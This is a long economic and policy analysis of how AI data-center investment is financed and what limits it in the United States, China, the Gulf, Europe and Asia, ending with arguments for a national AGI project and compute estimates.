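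The narrow legal argument is sound, but a bondholder faces at least as much uncertainty with a data center as with a pool of car loans. For every $1 billion of bonds, the sponsor may now sell the $50 million of risk that it would have had to keep. CFi.CN's *AI数据中心债监管意外松绑 401k投资风险悄然上升* (2026), a brief Chinese financial news item, puts the market at over $60 billion and reports that many American retirement accounts hold these bonds through funds. If sponsors had kept 5 percent of the whole market, they would have held only about $3 billion, so the decision matters more for investor protection than for how much the industry can raise.

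The letter has no legal force (Stan 2026, *Data centre securitisation*), so a later SEC could take another view without waiting for Congress. Banks' capital rules use a different definition (Mondaq, *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS*). Lawyers urge caution about applying the letter's reasoning to bonds backed by chips, which depend more on rental payments and the resale value of used chips (Mondaq, *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies The Exchange Act ABS Analysis*).

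### Competing with a $40 trillion federal debt

AI companies and the US government borrow from many of the same savers. An insurance company, for example, can buy a Treasury bond or an Amazon bond. The federal debt passed $40 trillion in 2026, and investors and other outside holders own about $32 trillion of it. Axios' *America's capital crunch* reports that the Treasury must refinance $9.7 trillion this fiscal year and cover a deficit of about $2.1 trillion. If the government and the technology companies together want to borrow more than savers will lend at current rates, both have to pay higher interest, and so do people who want a mortgage.

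Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned in November that AI borrowing could raise governments' costs or crowd out other investment, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had found little evidence of crowding out. By November, the bank thought AI borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates worldwide, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

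A rough calculation suggests that the effect is still small. At the pace of the first ten months, AI-related borrowing will reach about $800 billion this year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. The Congressional Budget Office has used a rule of thumb that long-term interest rates rise by about 0.02 percentage points when federal debt rises by 1 percent of GDP. If corporate debt has the same effect, then

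2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 percentage points.

A year of AI borrowing at this pace would raise interest rates by about 0.05 percentage points, which adds about $200 a year to the interest on a new $400,000 mortgage. The Treasury would pay about $6 billion more a year on the $11.8 trillion it has to borrow this year. Five years of AI borrowing at this pace would raise rates by a quarter of a point, which people would notice.

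The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the $800 billion replaces older debt and takes no new savings. But spending without borrowing also uses up savings, because cash that Alphabet puts into a data center can't go into Treasury bonds or to shareholders who might have bought them. Even if the true effect is three times as large, AI doesn't explain why long-term Treasury yields are at their highest since 2007. The ECB attributes the rise in yields mainly to inflation and worries about government finances.

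Higher interest rates don't hurt the largest companies much. An extra percentage point on $800 billion of debt costs $8 billion a year, about 1 percent of what the four biggest spenders will invest in 2026. But the cost of capital has risen significantly in recent months for borrowers with lower credit quality, Barr says in a speech excerpted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026).

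### How investors reacted in 2026

Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent in July, the day after the company raised its planned capex for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, according to a Barron's article in Mint. They fell more than 12 percent after its third-quarter results in October. Amazon's and Meta's shares fell less, and Microsoft's hardly moved. In LaC News24's view, investors were distinguishing companies that can fund their own growth from those that can't.

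November was worse. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, though they later recovered part of it. At the 2026 rate, $4 trillion is about four years of worldwide AI investment. Over three months the main share indexes fell by only 4 to 6 percent, and Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* says other markets were little affected. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies shelved some planned bond sales.

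AI companies could still raise money. SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for chips in the same month. Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above their offer price on December 4, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The hyperscalers raised their spending plans between January and October. Shareholders who dislike a company's spending can sell, but a profitable company doesn't need their money, and at Alphabet and Meta the founders control most of the votes.

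By August, five suppliers that depend heavily on AI capex had returned 100 percent on average since the start of the year, while the five hyperscalers had lost 3.6 percent. Shareholders apparently expected the spending to go ahead but doubted that the hyperscalers would be the ones to profit from it.

Optimists answer that customers are already paying. Jessica Wachter, whose model of company spending appeared earlier, told Barron's that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth shows that people will pay for AI, and that these labs are the hyperscalers' customers. She sees roughly the ordinary risk of owning shares. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in one year, which supports her view. Growth slowed to about 47 percent in the latest quarter, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

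AI labs get some of the money they spend from their own suppliers. Barr counts more than $100 billion that hyperscalers and chipmakers have invested in AI labs and young cloud companies, which then rent or buy computing power from those investors. That is a large sum for the labs, but it accumulated over several years and equals only a tenth of worldwide AI investment in 2026, so it can't account for most of the demand.

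Earning enough revenue to cover the spending is the harder problem. Suppose companies invest $1 trillion in the same mix as Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, with 68 percent going to computing equipment. If that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the buildings and power supply last 20 years, and financing costs 5 percent a year, the investment has to bring in about $240 billion in the first year, before electricity and staff costs. Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Advertising, cloud services and other labs can supply the rest for one year's investment, but the companies expect to invest at least as much again next year.

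Even if the optimists are wrong, the country may keep something of value. The financial historian John Turner calls this a "useful bubble", in which investors lose money but the public benefits from what they financed, such as railroads. AI chips wear out much faster than rails, so more of the benefit would have to come from buildings, power lines and better models.

### Would investors or politics stop the growth first?

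The largest companies can borrow a great deal more. Let D be their debt, I their capex and F their operating cash flow. Ignoring dividends and buybacks, debt at the end of a year is

D(t) = D(t − 1) + I(t) − F(t).

The table shows debt as a multiple of yearly cash flow, assuming $800 billion of debt at the end of 2026, Bank of America's forecast for 2027, and cash flow growth of 20 percent a year after that.

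| Yearly growth in capex after 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 12% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Lenders often become uneasy when a safe borrower's debt passes about three times its yearly cash earnings. On the fastest path, the companies would reach that level around the end of 2030, when AI investment would be about 7.5 percent of US GDP. If their cash flow grew by only 10 percent a year, they would pass it during 2030. The real limit would probably come earlier, because the calculation leaves out leases and lenders would anticipate the debt.

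Labs and data center developers would reach the limit of what they can raise long before Microsoft would, since they need new money almost every year. Some of their loans come due between 2027 and 2029, and iAfrica cites a warning from the rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance. If a large lab couldn't raise money, it would rent less computing power, and the hyperscalers would have less reason to build.

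Investors can also act much faster than governments. They can stop buying weak borrowers' bonds within weeks and in every state at once, while Texas's eight-week permit pause did not affect most projects. If AI investment keeps growing by about 50 percent a year, investors will probably stop that growth before voters or legislators do, as they did with the railroads in 1873.

Political opposition could still affect the timing. A data center that opens a year late earns no rent for that year, so lenders who expect more moratoriums will charge more or refuse the loan. A national moratorium would have a much larger effect, but it has little support in Congress so far.

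Slower growth would reverse the order. At 25 percent a year, AI investment would pass 5 percent of GDP in 2032, when the companies' debt would still be only about 1.6 times their cash flow. Lenders would have no strong reason to object by then, and only voters and the officials they elect would be likely to stop the growth.

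## Do governments in other countries have more room?

No other large economy has tested how much AI spending its people would accept, because none spends even half as large a share of GDP on AI as the United States does. China's leaders don't face competitive elections and the Gulf monarchies have few voters, but both face other limits on spending, such as debt, a shortage of chips and, in the Gulf, a war. Europe and most Asian democracies announce large programs that contain little new public money.

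Announced totals can't be compared directly with yearly American investment. If a country plans to spend a sum A over n years and its yearly GDP is Y, the yearly share is

A ÷ (n × Y).

A plan worth 5 percent of GDP over five years averages 1 percent a year. Many totals also include private money that the government only hopes to attract.

### What China's companies spend

In China, as in the United States, companies pay for most AI investment. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study of 13 companies, projects that they will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. China's National Development and Reform Commission (2026) put the country's 2025 GDP at 140.19 trillion yuan, so the projected 2026 spending equals about 0.7 percent of 2025 GDP, compared with Goldman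 Sachs' estimate of 1.8 percent for the United States.

A Chinese research group affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum estimates that China spends about a quarter as much on AI as the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The usual comparison, which uses the capital spending of large technology firms, puts China at an eighth. The group instead counts $160 billion of capital spending across the whole country and adds $60 billion for training and running models. But some of that $60 billion is probably rent for data centers already counted in the $160 billion. Without the $60 billion, China's spending is about 0.8 percent of GDP, close to the figure from Rhodium's data.

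Much of Rhodium's 2026 total for Chinese AI investment depends on the plans of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The company has discussed capital spending of up to $70 billion this year, after spending about $25 billion in 2025. *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars) reports that ByteDance would pay for much of this from its profits and reviews the figure at least every quarter. If it spent only half of the $70 billion, Rhodium's total would fall by about a quarter.

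China also gets less computing power for its money when it buys Chinese chips. Goldman Sachs found that these chips require two to four times as much capital spending as imported ones for the same computing power, according to udn's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. At that rate, 1 percent of GDP spent on Chinese chips buys as much computing power as 0.25 to 0.5 percent spent on imported ones. Cheaper land and construction offset some of the difference, but chips and servers make up most of the cost of a data center.

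### What the Chinese state adds

The Chinese government invests in AI mainly through guidance funds, which use public money to attract private investors to industries the government favors. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that these funds have raised 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments over two decades. That is more than 5 percent of a year's GDP, but investors haven't paid in all of it, and the total includes infrastructure funds. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if a quarter of the full 7.7 trillion had gone to AI, the investment would have averaged less than 100 billion yuan a year, or about 0.07 percent of current GDP.

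The newer funds are larger but still modest. In January 2025 the government created a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, which is 0.04 percent of one year's GDP. The latest round of its main semiconductor fund is nearly six times that size. Local governments also offer AI companies cheap land, infrastructure subsidies, tax breaks and faster approvals, according to a Moody's report described in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The funds don't include that help, so they understate the state's contribution, and nobody seems to have added up what the help is worth.

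The central government may be preparing to pay for far more. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years, or about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, on data centers run mostly by state companies. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and it would be on top of spending by private firms such as Alibaba. But *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) notes that the plan was still in early discussions in June 2026 and that the government had not confirmed it.

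The official figure is larger, and more of the money would come from companies. In July the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This forecast probably overlaps with the draft plan, so the two shouldn't be added together. It is also surprisingly low, given that Rhodium expects companies to spend more than 2.1 trillion yuan in 2026 and 2027 alone. That would leave less than 1.9 trillion for the following three years. Unless the two forecasts count different things, the planners are assuming that investment will fall after 2027.

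### A grid plan that covers much more than AI

China's largest announced sum is 5 trillion yuan to expand its power grid. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that Moody's describes the plan as an expansion for AI and data centers worth 4 percent of GDP. That figure divides five years of spending by one year of GDP. The plan costs about 0.7 percent of GDP a year.

Most of this spending would probably happen without AI. State Grid, which is responsible for 4 trillion of the 5 trillion yuan, says its investment should serve China's climate goals and allow about 200 GW of new wind and solar power a year (Zheng, 2026, *State Grid plans massive investments for 15th Five-Year Plan*). Fortune (2026) reports that the government also wants protection from shortages of imported oil and gas. State Grid's plan is 40 percent, or about 1.1 trillion yuan, larger than its previous one. Even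 if the entire increase were for data centers, it would equal about 0.16 percent of GDP a year.

China's two main grid companies invested nearly 400 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Two Power Grid Giants Ramp Up Fixed Asset Investment*. This investment may help AI later, since American developers are short of spare power more than anything else. But a lack of electricity isn't holding China's AI companies back now.

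A still larger program, the Six Networks, covers electricity, water, telecommunications, computing, logistics and underground pipes. The brokerage China Securities estimates that it will cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030, or nearly 4 percent of GDP a year. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) reports that the government will borrow mostly for flood control and similar public works, and expects companies to pay for power and computing. So although its promoters link the program to AI, the state has kept most of its own money for other things.

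### What limits China without elections

Productive investment of all kinds made up 31 percent of China's GDP in 2024, compared with 17 percent in the United States, according to ITIF (2026). If the Chinese government could redirect a tenth of that investment to AI, AI investment would rise from 0.7 to nearly 4 percent of GDP without any cut in household consumption. The same increase as a share of GDP would take about a fifth of all productive investment in the United States.

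The shortage of chips is the most immediate obstacle. American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't make enough substitutes. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, according to Rhodium. The Chinese government also requires new data centers that receive any state funding to use Chinese AI chips, according to NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid*. Companies that take public money therefore have to accept less efficient equipment.

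Money may become a tighter limit than chips if chips get easier to buy. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in. Much of their cash comes from online shopping and advertising, which bring in less when Chinese households cut back. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's AI spending.

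Wang disagrees, arguing that a lack of funding isn't holding Chinese AI companies back, because the state keeps putting money into favored industries. She compares AI with electric cars, where hundreds of subsidized firms failed and the survivors became strong exporters. But her evidence comes largely from start-ups, and a robot maker needs far less capital than a company training frontier models. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

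The Chinese state could easily afford a $1 billion training run, which would take about 0.005 percent of China's GDP. Rhodium expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than frontier labs, so if DeepSeek lacks money, it is partly because the leadership has chosen to fund other things.

### Debt and idle data centers

Local governments are the weakest part of China's finances. For years they borrowed through companies they owned, which kept the debt off their official accounts, and repaid it partly by selling land to property developers. When property prices fell, that income fell too. Caixin Global (2026) reports that many local governments now hope AI will replace real estate, and are using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centers. Caixin considers this hope a mirage because AI creates far fewer jobs and brings in less money than housing did.

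Official figures for Chinese local governments' hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025. The improvement is smaller than it looks because Beijing has been replacing hidden loans with official bonds that local governments still have to repay. China's total debt passed 300 percent of GDP last year, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), and new bank lending fell by 17 percent in the first half of 2026.

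Some of the computing centers have few customers. World Journal, citing a Chinese financial site, reports that AI computing centers use less than 30 percent of their chips' capacity on average. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites an official figure that 71.4 percent of server racks across all data centers were occupied in June. Both figures can be true because a company can rent a rack and leave its chips idle. Older buildings often can't hold AI servers, so China can have empty data centers and still be short of suitable ones.

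China's leaders have started to criticize some computing projects. In October 2026 President Xi Jinping visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against blind competition and projects that ignored local conditions. In November a newspaper run by the Communist Party's training school said some localities had bought chips without checking whether anyone needed them. Xi's warning acts somewhat like a political limit, but it comes from the leadership and can change without a vote. But he seems to object to waste rather than total spending, and the NDRC, China's state planning agency, still expects trillions of yuan of investment.

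Investors have noticed how much depends on a few officials. Shares in the chip designer Biren fell 24.7 percent the day after the government announced an investigation of Shanghai's party chief, who had supported the city's AI industry. But the announcement didn't name any company, and chip stocks were already falling elsewhere in Asia.

American politicians are promising never to rescue AI companies, but Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, has publicly suggested preparing for a rescue. He said that if AI investments failed and caused a financial crisis, the government might have to support the economy and save some financial institutions, World Journal reports. Zhou is retired and can't commit the government to a rescue. But lenders who expect the state to step in will charge lower interest, as the earlier bailout example showed, and China has rescued many state-linked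 borrowers before.

### What Chinese people can refuse

Few Chinese people seem to protest against data centers. In the southwestern province of Guizhou, home to Huawei's largest data center, residents told reporters about new roads, universities and jobs near home. But The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* notes that the government tightly controls dissent, especially over national policy. An outsider therefore can't learn much from the absence of complaints. The residents may well mean what they say, and Guizhou is much poorer than the Virginia suburbs, so a new road matters more there.

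People in China do complain about AI's effect on jobs. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless taxis by booking rides and canceling them until the system stopped working (Semafor, *‘FOBO’ is driving China’s AI anxiety*). On October 23, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how fast they bring AI into industries that employ many people. According to Farquharson (2026) in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, no policy body of that rank had called for slower adoption so plainly before.

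ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* explains why such anger has few outlets. China's legal unions belong to a federation run by the Party, and the government jailed people who tried to organize independently in Shenzhen in 2018. Officials still respond to discontent, because they fear unrest. But the State Council's guidelines concern the use of AI and don't restrict building it. Slower adoption could still reduce investment by leaving data centers with fewer customers.

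### The Gulf states

Qatar has announced the largest project relative to the size of its economy. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's gas income, plans to put $20 billion into data centers and computing infrastructure. Moody's puts this at 9 percent of GDP. Spread over five years, it would take 1.8 percent a year, the same as the American share. However, Qatar would split the cost with the investment firm Brookfield, and some of the money may be invested outside the country.

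For a country with a large sovereign wealth fund, the size of the fund is a better yardstick than GDP. Qatar's fund holds more than $500 billion, so paying the full $20 billion would use less than 4 percent of it. Households would pay no new tax, and the fund would replace some of its shares or hotels with data centers. Qatar's citizens are also a small minority of its residents, and in 2024 the country abolished elections to its advisory council. Few people are therefore in a position to object, and they would hardly notice the cost.

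Democracies can have this freedom too, as Norway does. TS Lombard estimates that Norway, which has oil wealth and cheap hydropower, spends about the same share of GDP on AI as Saudi Arabia.

Gulf governments can also build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, compares ten countries as sites for a 100-megawatt data center. In the United Arab Emirates, a large project takes about 22 months from approval to working chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve a data center first.

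But the Gulf states don't make advanced AI chips and need American permission to import the best ones. In November 2025 the US government allowed one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A rack of 72 costs about $4 million, so each company can buy up to roughly $2 billion of equipment. Qatar's fund could pay for ten times as much, but the US might not allow the purchase.

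War has become the other limit. Iran has threatened AI sites in the region, including OpenAI's planned data center in the Emirates. After fighting began between the United States and Iran, the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, insuring an $8.2 billion campus would cost $410 million, if an insurer would agree.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the Emirates would be worth about 1.7 percent less than one in the United States if the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10 percent and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. In their worse case, with a year's delay and a 1 percent premium, it would be worth 7.8 percent less. Both premiums are well below the 5 percent in their own example, so the loss would be greater if premiums stayed that high.

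Dependence on oil income limits Gulf governments too, but more slowly. Gulf rulers keep their citizens' support partly through public jobs and subsidies, which they have to fund even when oil prices fall. Saudi Arabia has already scaled back Neom, the desert city that was its most ambitious project. Gulf governments could scale back an AI program in the same way, without a vote.

### Europe's €200 billion

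In February 2025, the European Union announced InvestAI, a program with a target of €200 billion, which is about as much as the EU's whole budget for a year. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, money they might have invested anyway. The European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped to add €50 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large computing centers for training AI. It said its first contributions would come from existing EU research and digital programs.

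Even the full sum, spread over five years, would be only about 0.2 percent of the EU's GDP a year. Progress has also been slow. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. A year later it still hadn't issued the formal call for proposals, and no construction had begun, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that the EU hosts less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power.

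No European electorate has rejected the program, because it has cost little so far. The EU's budget is about 1 percent of its members' national income, and national governments argue over every increase. A large AI budget would have to compete with defense and farm subsidies. Most of the chips it paid for would come from an American company.

Britain had a fiscal dispute of this kind over sums small enough that the government could cancel the spending easily and restore it almost as easily. In August 2024 a new Labour government canceled £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its predecessor hadn't set aside the money. Ten months later it revived the supercomputer and promised £2 billion for its AI plan over about four years, which is less than 0.02 percent of GDP a year.

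Private investment hasn't made up the difference. According to Apricitas, British spending on computers in early 2026 was still below its 2022 peak, and spending in the EU and Japan had not risen rapidly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that investors put $4.5 billion into British AI companies in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States.

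### Japan, South Korea and India

South Korea has made the boldest commitment of any large democracy. The government's own AI spending is about 0.4 percent of GDP, according to Moody's. It has also set up a 150 trillion won fund for AI, chips and other advanced industries, which Moody's puts at 5.7 percent of GDP over five years. That comes to 1.1 percent a year, but AI will receive only part of it. About half of the fund should come from government-guaranteed bonds, and the rest from banks and other private investors. Voters elected the president who proposed the fund, which suggests that they tolerate it, although they had many other reasons to choose him.

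Korea has found it harder to build than to raise money. More than half of its power grid projects have run late in recent years. One line from the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind its original 2019 completion date. In 2024, after residents objected, the city of Hanam refused to let the national power company expand a substation for that line. An appeals body later overruled the city.

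In 2024, Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion in support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion is for subsidies and research, and the rest is investments, loans and guarantees, which may cost less than their face value. Much of the support goes to chip factories. The government itself has little AI computing power. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, whereas OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer ones by December 2025. Japan's public debt is more than twice its GDP, so rising interest rates could make further promises expensive.

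India's government has committed very little money to AI. Its national AI program has a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years, less than 0.01 percent of GDP a year. In late 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together promised to invest more than $65 billion in India, though not all of it is for AI. India has also offered foreign cloud companies a long tax holiday, which costs the government nothing until there are profits to tax. Indian voters bear little of the cost of this investment, but most of the profits will go to American shareholders.

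| Program | Announced total | Yearly share of GDP | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, data centers | 2 trillion yuan over five years | 0.3% | Mostly state borrowing, unconfirmed |
| China, power grid | 5 trillion yuan over five years | 0.7% | State companies, under way, mostly not for AI |
| Qatar | $20 billion | 1.8% if spent in five years | State fund and a foreign partner, announced |
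| European Union | €200 billion | 0.2% if spent in five years | Three-quarters private pledges |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion over about four years | Under 0.02% | Budgeted public money |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion over about seven years | 0.2% | Subsidies, loans and guarantees, much of it for chips |
| South Korea | 150 trillion won over five years | 1.1% | Half government-backed, AI is only one of the uses |
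| India | ₹104 billion over five years | Under 0.01% | Budgeted public money |

Qatar and South Korea are the only countries in the table whose programs approach the American share, and neither has spent most of the money.

### Resistance to data centers abroad

A government can attract AI investment without subsidizing it if it can get data centers approved and connected quickly. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, while losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. They therefore advise governments to shorten approvals rather than offer subsidies. This would save public money, but it would also leave nearby residents less time to object.

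Ireland has let data centers use a larger share of its electricity than any other country has, 22 percent of metered consumption in 2024. Around 2021 the grid operator, worried about blackouts, stopped accepting new data centers near Dublin, and the pause was meant to last until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy requiring large data centers to provide power plants or batteries that can match their demand. Engineers and regulators, rather than voters, imposed these limits because power was running short, even though Ireland depends heavily on American technology companies for its tax revenue.

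In the Netherlands, local voters did play a part. The council of the small town of Zeewolde approved Meta's plan for a very large data center. In March 2022 a party that opposed the project won the local election, and Meta suspended the plan shortly afterwards. The national government had already imposed a nine-month pause on new hyperscale data centers while it wrote stricter rules.

Finland has cool weather, cheap power and a high rank in the Carnegie model, but Google recently had to halt work on two data centers there after local protests led to an environmental review, according to The Week. In 2025 British ministers approved data centers in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire that local councils had refused. Overruling councils may get individual projects built faster, but it also makes ministers responsible for them at the next election.

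These cases look much like the American ones. They are too few to show whether opposition abroad is as common, and nobody seems to publish a worldwide count. Most countries also have far fewer data centers than the United States, so many towns haven't yet had a reason to object. Opposition could grow if American restrictions pushed projects overseas. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

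### Why enthusiasm doesn't show willingness to pay

People in Asia are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. A 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling firm Ipsos found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian 2026) cites a Stanford report in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans.

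Surveys of this kind usually reach people online, who in poorer countries tend to be richer, younger and more urban than the population as a whole. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Qian adds that many Chinese families concluded from the mass layoffs of the 1990s that people who resisted change were left behind, so they may rush to use AI because they are afraid of it. Other surveys support this. In one by Tencent's research institute, nearly 80 percent of respondents worried that AI would devalue their skills, according to ChinaTalk.

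Even sincere enthusiasm is little evidence of willingness to pay, because these surveys, like the American polls, don't include a price. Chinese consumers like AI apps but rarely pay for them, and they dislike paying for online services in general. ByteDance's chatbot has more than 300 million monthly users, but the company is only now preparing to charge for subscriptions.

Comparing countries doesn't reveal much of a link between public enthusiasm and AI spending either. Chinese respondents are about twice as likely as Americans to see AI as beneficial, but China spends less than half as large a share of its GDP on it. American companies spend more than any other country's despite public doubts, because the United States has richer technology firms, deeper capital markets and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Enthusiasm may still make people more tolerant of a data center nearby, but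 pollsters would have to ask about that separately.

South Korea would be a good place to ask people directly about the cost, because its government has already named a sum, 150 trillion won for its fund. That is nearly 7 million won, or roughly $4,500, per household.

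## Would rivalry with China or an emergency raise the limit?

The United States invests about 1.8 percent of GDP in AI and China about 0.7 percent, so Americans who appeal to rivalry are asking the country to protect a lead. Appeals to rivalry worked for Apollo, which Congress funded even though most voters thought it wasn't worth the cost. Some writers expect fear of China to lead to much more spending on AI.

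### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, made the best-known version of the argument after leaving OpenAI. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Congress, he wrote, "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". His reasoning has four steps:

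1. AI much smarter than people would decide wars, so a lead of a few months could be decisive.
2. Private labs can't keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon.
3. A lead of about two years would leave time to make the AI safe, whereas a close race would push both countries to cut corners.
4. Governments ignore a danger like this until it is close, and then act all at once.

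Aschenbrenner bases the last step, about willingness to spend, on the US response to Covid-19. In early March 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, yet within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects a similar shift once AI helps amateurs make bioweapons, hacks critical systems, or turns out to have been stolen by China.

Congress spent quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Senate passed the largest relief bill by 96 votes to 0. Most Covid relief went to households, employers and hospitals, whereas an AI project would pay chipmakers, power companies and AI labs, which are much less popular.

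In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), but the commission did not specify a budget. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which would require manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

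The DX rating might do more for AI than the contracts, because data center developers can raise money but wait years for transformers and turbines. The rating would cost the Treasury almost nothing. Utilities and factories that needed the same equipment would wait longer, and few voters would know why. The rating would not get developers zoning approval, however.

Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also asked in 2025 for a large federal effort to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI production. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes two AI proposals: security reviews for Chinese models in sensitive uses, and a rule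 that exporters of advanced chips to China must show that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity America needs. These two measures would restrict trade with China and require little public money.

Some later advocates want the government and companies to share the cost. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in Hamiltonian Journal, political science student Benson Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium modeled on SEMATECH, a partnership that helped American chipmakers catch up with Japan. The Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, and fourteen companies paid the rest. To protect the consortium in Congress, Pham would spread power projects, defense contracts and university research across many districts. The interstate highways won votes in a similar way. But even a federal contribution a hundred times SEMATECH's would be only $10 billion a year,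 or 0.03 percent of GDP.

### What a national project could build

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a post for Epoch AI, estimated what such a project could achieve by the end of 2027. They imagined that the government would start it, pool the private sector's chips, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo-era NASA did at their peaks. They put NASA's peak at 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. (The Congressional Research Service's figures imply about 0.6 percent.)

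Their first estimate multiplies three years of spending by the computation that a dollar buys:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Here 0.8 is the fraction of the money spent on hardware, and 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computation per dollar. An Nvidia H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar of its price. A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach 0.4 of their top speed in practice, and less precise arithmetic doubles the result.

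Their second estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model at the time.

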